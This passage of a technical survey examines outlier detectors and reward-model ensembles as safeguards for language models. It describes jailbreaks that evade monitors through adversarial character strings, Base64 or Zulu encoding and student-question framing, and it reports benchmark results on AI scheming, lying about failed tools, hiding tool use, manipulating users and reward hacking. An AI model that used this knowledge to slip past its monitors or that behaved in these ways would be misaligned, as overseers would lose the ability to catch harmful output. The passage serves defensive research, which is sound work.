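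The larger gap is that nearly all of this evidence concerns factual error rather than harm. When the mathematics model gives up, its written reasoning mentions a theorem it cannot recall or a contradiction it has run into. Similar difficulties arise in history and medicine, which may be why the habit of giving up carries over to those subjects. But an input that safety training does not cover need not be difficult. A model can read out an address, or write a blackmail email when continuing a story in which an AI would write one, without running into any such difficulty.

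In principle, the same reward could be used to train for those cases by replacing "right" with "acceptable". The model should then act only when the probability that its response falls in G(x) is above c. But someone has to score the responses during training. A program can check the answer to a competition problem, whereas deciding whether to give out a tenant's address takes a judgement about that situation, and the safety training has gaps because such judgements were scarce.

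## Can a separate detector recognise unfamiliar inputs?

An out-of-distribution detector needs only a collection of familiar inputs, called the reference data, and flags any input that lies far from them. It requires no judgements about what is harmful, whereas training a model to abstain from harm requires many. If models mostly misbehave on inputs unlike those in their safety training, such a detector could find these inputs without any examples of the misbehaviour.

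### From text to distance

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. The language model's own activations can be used instead. The detector measures the input's distance from the reference data and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of distances within the reference data, about 1% of familiar inputs should cause false alarms.

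Plain distance from the average reference point ignores the shape of the data. The Mahalanobis distance takes it into account:

d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ),

where f(x) is the embedding of x, μ is the average embedding of the reference data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose a bakery's ordering assistant describes each order by two numbers, guests and cakes, both in standard deviations from the average. Bigger parties buy more cakes, so the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9. For an order with values a and b, the formula becomes

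d = √( (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19 ).

| Order | Guests | Cakes | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wedding | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Small party, many cakes | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

If the reference orders follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile is about 3.6 for plain distance and 3.0 for Mahalanobis distance. Both orders fall below the plain-distance cutoff, but Mahalanobis distance flags the small party's order because its two numbers, each ordinary on its own, hardly ever occur together.

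The Mahalanobis distance works best when the reference data form a single cluster. If the bakery takes only birthday and wedding orders, an order halfway between them lies near the average and gets a low score, although nobody has placed one like it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the k-th closest reference point.

Another approach is to model the probability of the reference data and flag inputs that have a low probability. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text's tokens low probabilities. A well-known flaw of such density models is that they can give unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of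 animals and vehicles.

A biased coin shows how unfamiliar data can have a high likelihood. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But so many sequences have about ten tails that almost every real run is one of them. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set. A run of 100 heads falls outside this set and should arouse suspicion, but a detector that rejects only low-likelihood inputs would accept it.

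### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that measures how typical a new prompt is of harmless prompts. Its reference prompts are about 40,000 harmless ones from public collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and it uses no harmful examples. Three encoders embed each prompt. For each encoder, the filter draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours, and computes whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts, and computes whether any reference prompts fall inside, and what share. A statistical model fitted to safe prompts turns the resulting twelve numbers, four per encoder, into a score.

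The researchers tested the filter on 18 benchmarks. Their main measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection: they set the threshold so that the filter flags 95% of the harmful prompts, and count the share of harmless prompts it flags at that setting. This is more informative than AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The table compares one version of the filter with PolyGuard, a safety classifier, and Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer (false-alarm rates in per cent, lower is better):

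| Source of harmful prompts | Trust the Typical | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5 | 22.2 | 10.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17.2 | 54.5 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3 | 66.5 | 95.6 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45.4 | 72.0 | 98.0 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 87.6 | 72.7 | 84.3 |
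| XSTest (harmful questions) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 73.8 |

The first rows are impressive for a filter that has had no harmful examples, though the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is. Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement on the best alternative, but that alternative is DuoGuard, at 75.2%, and both classifiers in the table did better. Some other classifiers output only "safe" or "unsafe". If such a classifier misses more than 5% of harmful prompts, it can reach 95% detection only by flagging everything, which automatically makes its false-alarm rate 100%.

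The filter's accuracy also depends on the encoder and on which prompts are batched together. In a repeat with a larger encoder, its false-alarm rate on OffensEval was 41%. Half of the filter's features depend on which other new prompts are in the batch, and in a separate test, leaving those features out raised the false-alarm rate on OffensEval from 0.1% to 22.5%. The filter may therefore work better when it receives many similar harmful prompts together than in a deployment where a few harmful prompts arrive among thousands of ordinary ones.

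### Harm or style?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that harmful prompts must deviate from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for toxic text. In one comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944. But when they used it on harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest. Values so far below 0.5 mean that the harmful requests usually lay closer to the centre of the safe data than the safe prompts did. Perhaps this is because many of the harmful requests are short, plain questions, while the safe prompts vary widely.

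Where the full filter does well, it may be recognising the style of a dataset rather than harm, because in most of these tests the safe and harmful prompts came from different groups of datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, showed how much such differences can help a classifier. He collected 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the activations of language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts to 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close this gap. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

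Fomin's classifiers learned from labelled attacks, but the same problem affects the tests in *Trust the Typical*. The paper's filter had a false-alarm rate below 1% when the harmful prompts concerned computer code and the safe ones were general instructions and chats. A detector that flagged every question about code would have done well on that test. The filter also recognised harmful prompts in more than 14 languages after training on what Ganguly and colleagues describe as safe English text, but the test did not pair these prompts with harmless ones in each language.

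The test on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse, is better matched. The filter had a false-alarm rate of 22–25%, compared with 15% for the classifier LlamaGuard 3. But the filter used 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts as reference data, so these borderline questions were no longer unfamiliar inputs.

Matched controls test more directly whether a classifier detects harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on model activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, with nearly perfect accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one about making bread. The classifiers labelled 63–92% of these harmless copies as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the copies to remove the sentence patterns,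 accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The classifiers also flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which include the question about killing a Python process.

Those classifiers relied on style even though they had labels to learn from. An outlier detector has no labels that could separate style from harm, so it is probably at least as vulnerable. *What Intermediate Layers Know* reports that changes in entropy separated harmful prompts from safe ones less well when the safe prompts were about sensitive topics. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Detectors that rely on surface cues often flag such questions.

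Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which the safe and harmful texts came from the same source, HH-RLHF, a collection of paired responses in which people preferred one to the other. No method did much better than chance. The researchers blame the reference data, because even the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic text and the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word. This makes the test unusually hard, but it also means the methods cannot rely on differences in style between datasets.

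The filter's results were more encouraging on 46 jailbreaks that present harmful requests as a student's questions. With ordinary prompts from Dolly as reference data, it caught them at a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. A stricter test would include harmless student questions in the same format.

### Harmful requests in ordinary prose

The landlord's assistant gets a request for a former tenant's address every week. If the reference data come from past conversations, the request closely resembles many of them, and no measure of distance will flag it. Distance measures will also miss jailbreaks that imitate harmless prompts well enough.

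Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that jailbreak prompts often overlap with harmless prompts in a model's activations. As the model writes its response, however, the activations drift towards those of openly malicious instructions. Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens before the drift set in, while Vicuna-7B drifted almost at once. Their monitor therefore follows the response, computing at each token

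risk = (distance from harmless instructions) − (distance from malicious instructions),

with Mahalanobis distances averaged over several layers and recent tokens. If the risk stays high for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the text is harmful. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, the system stopped 95% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate below 1.5%.

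These are good results, but the system measures more than unfamiliarity. It uses 10,000 malicious instructions as reference data, and Liu and colleagues added the judge because a text can be near the malicious region without being harmful. The method also relies on the response becoming recognisably malicious, and a response that gives a tenant's street and house number might never do so.

### Several kinds of failure

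Most work on outlier detection for language models has concentrated on jailbreaks. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark, MOOD, with seven kinds of failure. Existing safety classifiers have already trained on vast collections of failures, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and checked that it contained essentially none of the seven. They then combined the classifier with outlier detectors by adding the scores:

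combined score = classifier score + λ · outlier score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. (The sum carries no statistical guarantee, though other ways of combining the scores can.) The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. With classifiers built on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the monitors flagged these percentages:

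| Conversations | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
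| Average of the seven | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Adding outlier detection helped on average, and it took less compute than using a bigger classifier. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier and an outlier detector did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone. Training on more varied data helped less reliably. When Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the failures and tested them on the seventh, the variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but on most of the others it added little beyond what similarities between the test sets could explain.

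The three rows near zero are discouraging because they concern an assistant acting with tools or writing software, where mistakes can do damage directly. In the training data, every tool call succeeded and was labelled "safe", so the classifier apparently learned that tool calls are safe in general. Perplexity did not help much, because a lie about a failed call may involve only a few unusual tokens, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them. Mahalanobis distance did better but still missed more than 90% of these failures.

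The Swahili row shows how a detector treats harmless inputs in a language missing from its reference data. The conversations were machine translations of familiar safe ones, and Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, false alarms fell to 7.6%, while the average detection rate for the seven failures stayed at 44.8%.

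This fix takes remarkably little effort. The new examples presumably add variance to the covariance matrix in the direction in which Swahili differs from English. But that would also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, and the benchmark has none. The classifier would then have to catch them. It never wrongly flagged harmless Swahili, but that could be because it copes well with the language or because it flags almost nothing in it.

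### Learning from what the detector flags

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), working with a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant, made this kind of repair routine in *AdaptiveGuard*. They had found that LlamaGuard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of such prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. In their system, a small classifier based on the 137-million-parameter model GPT-2 judges whether a prompt is safe. A separate outlier detector measures the prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the classifier's training data, and uses the smaller of the two. A prompt therefore counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from both averages, and detecting familiar unsafe prompts is left to the classifier.

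The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts made with ten techniques, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 3% of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test. The word "unseen" slightly overstates how unfamiliar the jailbreaks were, because the training included 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to teach the model to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The ordinary training prompts were also all shorter than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are much longer, so the detector might have recognised some jailbreaks by length alone.

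Each flagged prompt then triggers a small update to the classifier. For most kinds of attack, the classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on held-out prompts, though Base64 and Zulu took longer. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, so the updates did not undo its earlier training.

All the prompts in these updates were jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A live system would also flag harmless prompts, such as a customer's question in Swahili. If it learned to treat every flagged prompt as an attack, it could become worse at serving those customers. Somebody still has to judge particular situations, but only to decide which of the flagged prompts are harmless.

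### Thresholds on real traffic

Even a detector that ranks inputs well needs a threshold that still works after deployment. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, along with perplexity, on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a tidy public collection of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. On another collection of real prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

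Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but let more attacks through. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of jailbreaks called SAA, which add a string of odd characters to a request, yet it caught only 0.2% of them. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, which made the AUROC high, but almost all of them fell below the threshold, which only about 5% of harmless prompts exceeded. When the limit on false alarms was 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

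The odd characters turned out to hide the attack. On a broader set of SAA prompts, MTK caught 0.7% with the string attached and 96.9% without it. Perplexity, meanwhile, caught every SAA prompt on Llama-3. Whether an input looks unfamiliar depends on the space in which the detector measures it, and an addition that makes the text stranger to a reader can make its internal representation look more ordinary. (These attackers had not even tried to evade the detectors.)

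The choice of reference prompts also made a large difference. MTK compares each input with 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful prompts with ones resembling SAA attacks, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both SAA and the other families, whose average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. So adding examples of a known gap does not always fix it, although it worked well for Swahili.

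### When is the task learnable?

Better encoders and more reference data may improve detectors, but some failures have a more fundamental cause. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), which extends work from 2022, proves several impossibility theorems for detectors that must learn from familiar data alone.

A simple case shows how such a result can arise. Suppose that 10% of a bakery's ordinary orders fall in some region R of the embedding space, and that a detector's error is the average of its error rates on ordinary and foreign inputs. If all foreign inputs also fall in R, flagging R adds 5 percentage points to the error (half of the 10%) and passing it adds 50, so the detector should flag it. If all foreign inputs instead fall far from any ordinary order, flagging R still adds 5 points but catches no foreign inputs, so the detector should pass it. The ordinary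 orders are identical in both cases, so a detector trained only on them must treat R the same way in both. It will therefore do worse than the best rule in at least one case, however many orders it learns from.

Fang also found that the conditions behind some of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and worked out when detection is learnable in several practical settings. Definitions of learnability often require that one amount of data be enough in every case. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also considered a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount to differ from case to case. They showed that several of the negative results become positive under this standard.

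The weaker standard does not help in the bakery example, because the two worlds produce the same reference data no matter how much is collected. Telling the two worlds apart requires some knowledge of the foreign inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* and *TrajGuard* get this knowledge from collections of attacks and malicious instructions, so the problem of harms that nobody has collected yet remains.

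## How does an ensemble of reward models measure uncertainty?

A reward model learns from judges' comparisons of responses, so it has information about what makes a response good that a detector of unfamiliar inputs lacks. Its score r(x, y) is in effect an estimate of whether the response y belongs to G(x), the set of responses the developers would accept. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about a response, those comparisons probably don't determine whether it is acceptable.

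### From comparisons to scores

The formula that turns two scores into the odds of a judge's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If y⁺ is the response that the judge preferred and y⁻ is the other, the developer fits the reward model by minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the loss on that comparison is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly shifts the scores toward the judge's preference.

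The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to an input does not change the predictions, so a score of 1.4 has no fixed meaning.

A single score also doesn't show what evidence it is based on. Suppose a reward model gives two responses the same score. Its training data may have contained a thousand similar comparisons on which the judges disagreed, or no similar comparisons. The scores are equal in both cases, but the uncertainty is aleatoric in the first and epistemic in the second.

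### Why optimisation finds the errors

Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates, and a more thorough search finds larger errors. Suppose that all responses to a request are equally good and that the reward model's errors follow a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring of 10 responses is then overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2.

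*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that as a policy changes during training, it inevitably produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. An ordinary training algorithm gives the scores for these responses as much weight as any others. Accuracy on existing comparisons is therefore not enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model also has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation leads to, which in practice have included repetitive and very wordy ones.

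The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality improves for a time and then falls. To study this without paying human judges at every step, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model in 2023. The gold model labels the comparisons, and smaller "proxy" reward models learn from those labels. A policy then trains against the proxies, and the gold model scores the policy's outputs.

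### Building an ensemble

An ensemble of K reward models gives K scores for the same response. Their average r̄ serves as the estimate, and their spread as the uncertainty signal:

u(x, y) = √( Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) ).

The members have to differ, or the spread of their scores will be zero on every input. The simplest way is to change the random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) started every member from the same pretrained model and varied only the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Another way is to train each member on its own random sample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues decided against giving members less data because it makes each one less accurate.

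Running several full-sized reward models takes a lot of memory. To reduce this, the members of an ensemble can share the same original weights and each add a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction that often has less than 1% as many parameters. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinarily trained adapters were too alike. The ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly early in policy training and then did little to separate good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. Adding a training term that encourages the adapters to differ made the uncertainty rise more gradually. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the ensemble's accuracy hardly changed (71.0% before and 72.0% after), so the benefit was mainly a more useful uncertainty estimate.

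Ensemble members can even share an encoder. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three separate scoring layers, or heads, on one encoder. Policies trained against the lowest of the three scores did about as well on the gold model as policies trained against three full reward models.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten heads on a frozen body, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. On each of four benchmark sets, including one about safety, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3. Some of this variance could have come from constant offsets between the heads, which would be harmless, but the heads also disagreed about how much better the preferred response was.

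Some of this disagreement may come from unfinished training rather than missing data. When the body is frozen and the head is linear, fitting a head is a convex problem, so heads trained to convergence would agree wherever the comparisons determine the answer. These heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, so they may disagree even there.

### One head and a formula

A Bayesian last layer replaces the many heads with a calculation. It keeps one linear head, r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding of the input and response together, and works out how much θ could change while still fitting the comparisons. With a bell-curve prior on θ, the uncertainty of a score is approximately

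u(x, y) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, λ sets the strength of the prior, and the weight w is largest for comparisons that the model finds close. (Some versions set every w to 1 to save computation.)

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for politeness and one for how much private information the reply reveals. In all 99 training comparisons, the two replies differ by 1 in politeness and not at all in private information. With λ and every w equal to 1, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A reply with the embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while one with the embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the judges never compared replies that differed in private information.

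The formula has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, so this uncertainty is also a kind of distance from familiar data. But it measures the response along with the input, and only what the judges' choices give information about counts as familiar.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measure that sums over the embeddings of all training responses instead of the differences between paired responses. This version can miss gaps in the training data. If both responses in every comparison gave away an address, addresses would count as familiar, even though no judge had ever chosen between giving one away and withholding it.

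The method nonetheless worked well in tests. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, then recorded the method's uncertainty estimate while a policy trained against the proxy. The uncertainty grew as the proxy's scores drifted away from the gold model's. On summaries of Reddit posts, it tracked this gap better than the spread of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, and increasing that ensemble to five models did not fix its weaker tracking. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, so the experiment is better evidence for the method.

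*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods: small neural-network heads, adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to imitate an ensemble. Each method puts an interval around every response's score, and a preference between two responses counts as confident when their intervals do not overlap. Methods scored higher for confident correct preferences and lower for confident wrong ones.

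The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the neural-network heads beat it when they were trained on UltraFeedback data. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the encoder fixed improved a lot when that encoder had already been trained for reward modelling. Larger encoders brought diminishing returns, apparently because they made the reward models overconfident. The tests used a fixed benchmark, without a policy searching for weaknesses in the reward models.

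### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues tried three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** r̄
- **Minimum:** minₖ rₖ
- **Variance penalty:** r̄ − λ · variance of the rₖ

If one member greatly overrates a response, the mean goes up and the policy can exploit the error. The minimum is more cautious because a response scores well only if every member rates it well. The variance penalty lies between the two and requires choosing λ.

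Their experiment was the first to use such ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, which learned from comparisons on 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model 7 billion. In one condition they flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

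They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. They used values of n up to 12,500. The second was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n, all three rules raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, these first two rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering the final quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, which did noticeably lower the quality.

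Penalizing disagreement among the reward models helped because, without a penalty, training moved the policy toward outputs that the models scored differently. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose to about two and a half times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

Ensembles of four or five members worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, and going from four to five added little. Ahmed and colleagues used three heads on the grounds that larger ensembles had brought no gain, but this experiment did find a gain from using more than three members. The models were tiny by current standards, and a gold model may be easier to imitate than people are, because its labels contain random flips but none of the consistent biases that human judges might share.

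### One formula behind the rules

For years the choice between these rules was a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all of them from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution p, which an ensemble represents by giving each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a price for moving away from p:

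r̃ = minimum over Q of { average reward under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight onto the low scores. Substituting this back gives the pessimistic reward

r̃ = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) ).

When β is very large, moving away from p costs so much that the adversary leaves it alone, and r̃ is the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. In between, r̃ expands into a series,

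r̃ = mean − variance / (2β) + (third central moment) / (6β²) − …

If the scores follow a bell curve, every term after the second is zero. What remains is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Take ten reward models, of which eight score a response at 2 and two score it at −1, and let β = 1. The mean is 1.4. The exact pessimistic reward is

−log(0.8 · e⁻² + 0.2 · e¹) ≈ −log 0.652 ≈ 0.43.

The adversary's distribution puts 83% of its weight on the two dissenters, who make up 20% of the ensemble. The variance is 1.6, so the bell-curve approximation gives 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the minimum is −1. (Coste and colleagues divide by K instead of K − 1 when computing the variance, which would give 0.68.) Other values of β change the picture considerably:

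| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation is far below the lowest score that any member gave, which no reweighting of the ensemble could justify.

The approximation also ignores whether the outlying scores are higher or lower than the rest. Suppose eight models score a response at 0.8 and two score it at 3.8. The mean and variance are the same as before, so the variance penalty again gives 0.6, but the exact formula gives 1.01. Two unusually low scores are a reason for caution and should surely count for more than two unusually high ones, but only the exact formula treats the two cases differently.

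Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation, a variance penalty, as the default for small ensembles, because these estimate the higher terms poorly. With an ensemble of five, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the higher terms are worse. They report no experiments, and the formula does not determine how cautious to be. For simplicity, they set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, but note that the two serve different purposes and need not match.

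Pessimism is also a separate choice, since a Bayesian derivation in the same paper produces the formula with both signs reversed, β · log(average of exp(r/β)), which gives 1.79 in the first example. A policy trained on that reward would favour responses on which the models disagree. Pessimism makes sense because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward models mistakenly score too high.

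### Penalties in training

Most research on these ensembles uses them during training, to keep the policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to write summaries, using the mean score from their varied adapters as the reward, and the model still overoptimised. Subtracting the ensemble's uncertainty from that reward eliminated the problem and raised the gold score. They acknowledge that the penalty might also discourage responses that are good but unusual.

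The quality of the uncertainty measure affects the resulting policy. Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty with two measures, one based on last-layer uncertainty and one on three smaller reward models, and had GPT-4 and human raters compare the resulting policies. On summaries, the policy that used last-layer uncertainty won 64% of comparisons and lost 26%. On dialogue, it won 39.5% and lost 31%.

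Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently. They leave the score alone and multiply the penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀ by the variance of each response's score:

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The policy can move freely towards a high-scoring response if the heads give it similar scores, but has to stay close to its starting behaviour if their scores differ. In 80 training runs per method with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 29% of ordinary runs ended with a policy worse than the starting one, compared with 5% of variance-aware runs. The average reward did not differ significantly. The lower risk of a bad run is useful to anyone who can train only once, but part of it may come from a stronger penalty overall. If the variances during training were as large as on the benchmarks, the penalty was several times stronger, which alone would make the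 results more stable.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates and within a set of simulated annotators, and discounts rewards when either is high. This cut the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6%, but the experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models.

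All of these penalties apply to the inputs used in training. They may improve the policy's later behavior, but the ensemble is not used after training ends, so it does not flag a user's unfamiliar request.

### Abstaining at deployment

The ensemble could instead stay in use after training. The model would draft a response, the ensemble would score it before anyone saw it, and the system would abstain if the pessimistic reward fell below a threshold. The system could apply the same check to an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out.

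Suppose the landlord's assistant drafts a reply containing the former tenant's address, and the ten reward models score it as in the example, eight at 2 and two at −1. All ten give "butter" a score of 1 as something to put on toast. The address has a higher mean reward than the butter (1.4 against 1) but a lower pessimistic reward (0.43 against 1). A threshold of 0.7 on the pessimistic reward would release the butter and hold back the address, the opposite of what token entropy did.

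The example is not quite valid, because Bradley–Terry scores for different inputs have no common zero. One remedy would be to have each reward model also score a fallback reply to the same request, such as "I'd have to ask the former tenant first", and subtract that score from the original reply's, which cancels any constant added to both. If all ten models give the fallback a 1, the reply with the address has an average lead of 0.4 but a pessimistic lead of −0.57, so the system should use the fallback. This would work only if the judges' comparisons had included such replies.

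Direct tests of using an ensemble to decide when to abstain after deployment are hard to find. *RewardUQ* lists many applications of reward uncertainty, mostly penalising or filtering doubtful samples in training and choosing which comparisons to label next, but not this one. Hahami and colleagues mention related work that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) addresses abstention more directly by giving a language model an extra action that stops the response and triggers a fallback. The model receives a fixed reward for using this action, much like the middle value c for abstaining. The two methods could naturally be combined by comparing that fixed reward with an ensemble's pessimistic score.

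The best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues are the closest experimental support for using an ensemble to decide when to abstain, because best-of-n also scores finished drafts without changing the policy. In their experiments, cautious ensemble scores were better than a single reward model's scores at picking a good draft. But best-of-n always returns a draft, even if every draft is bad, and it compares only drafts for the same prompt. Abstention is harder because it needs a score that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses across all kinds of prompts.

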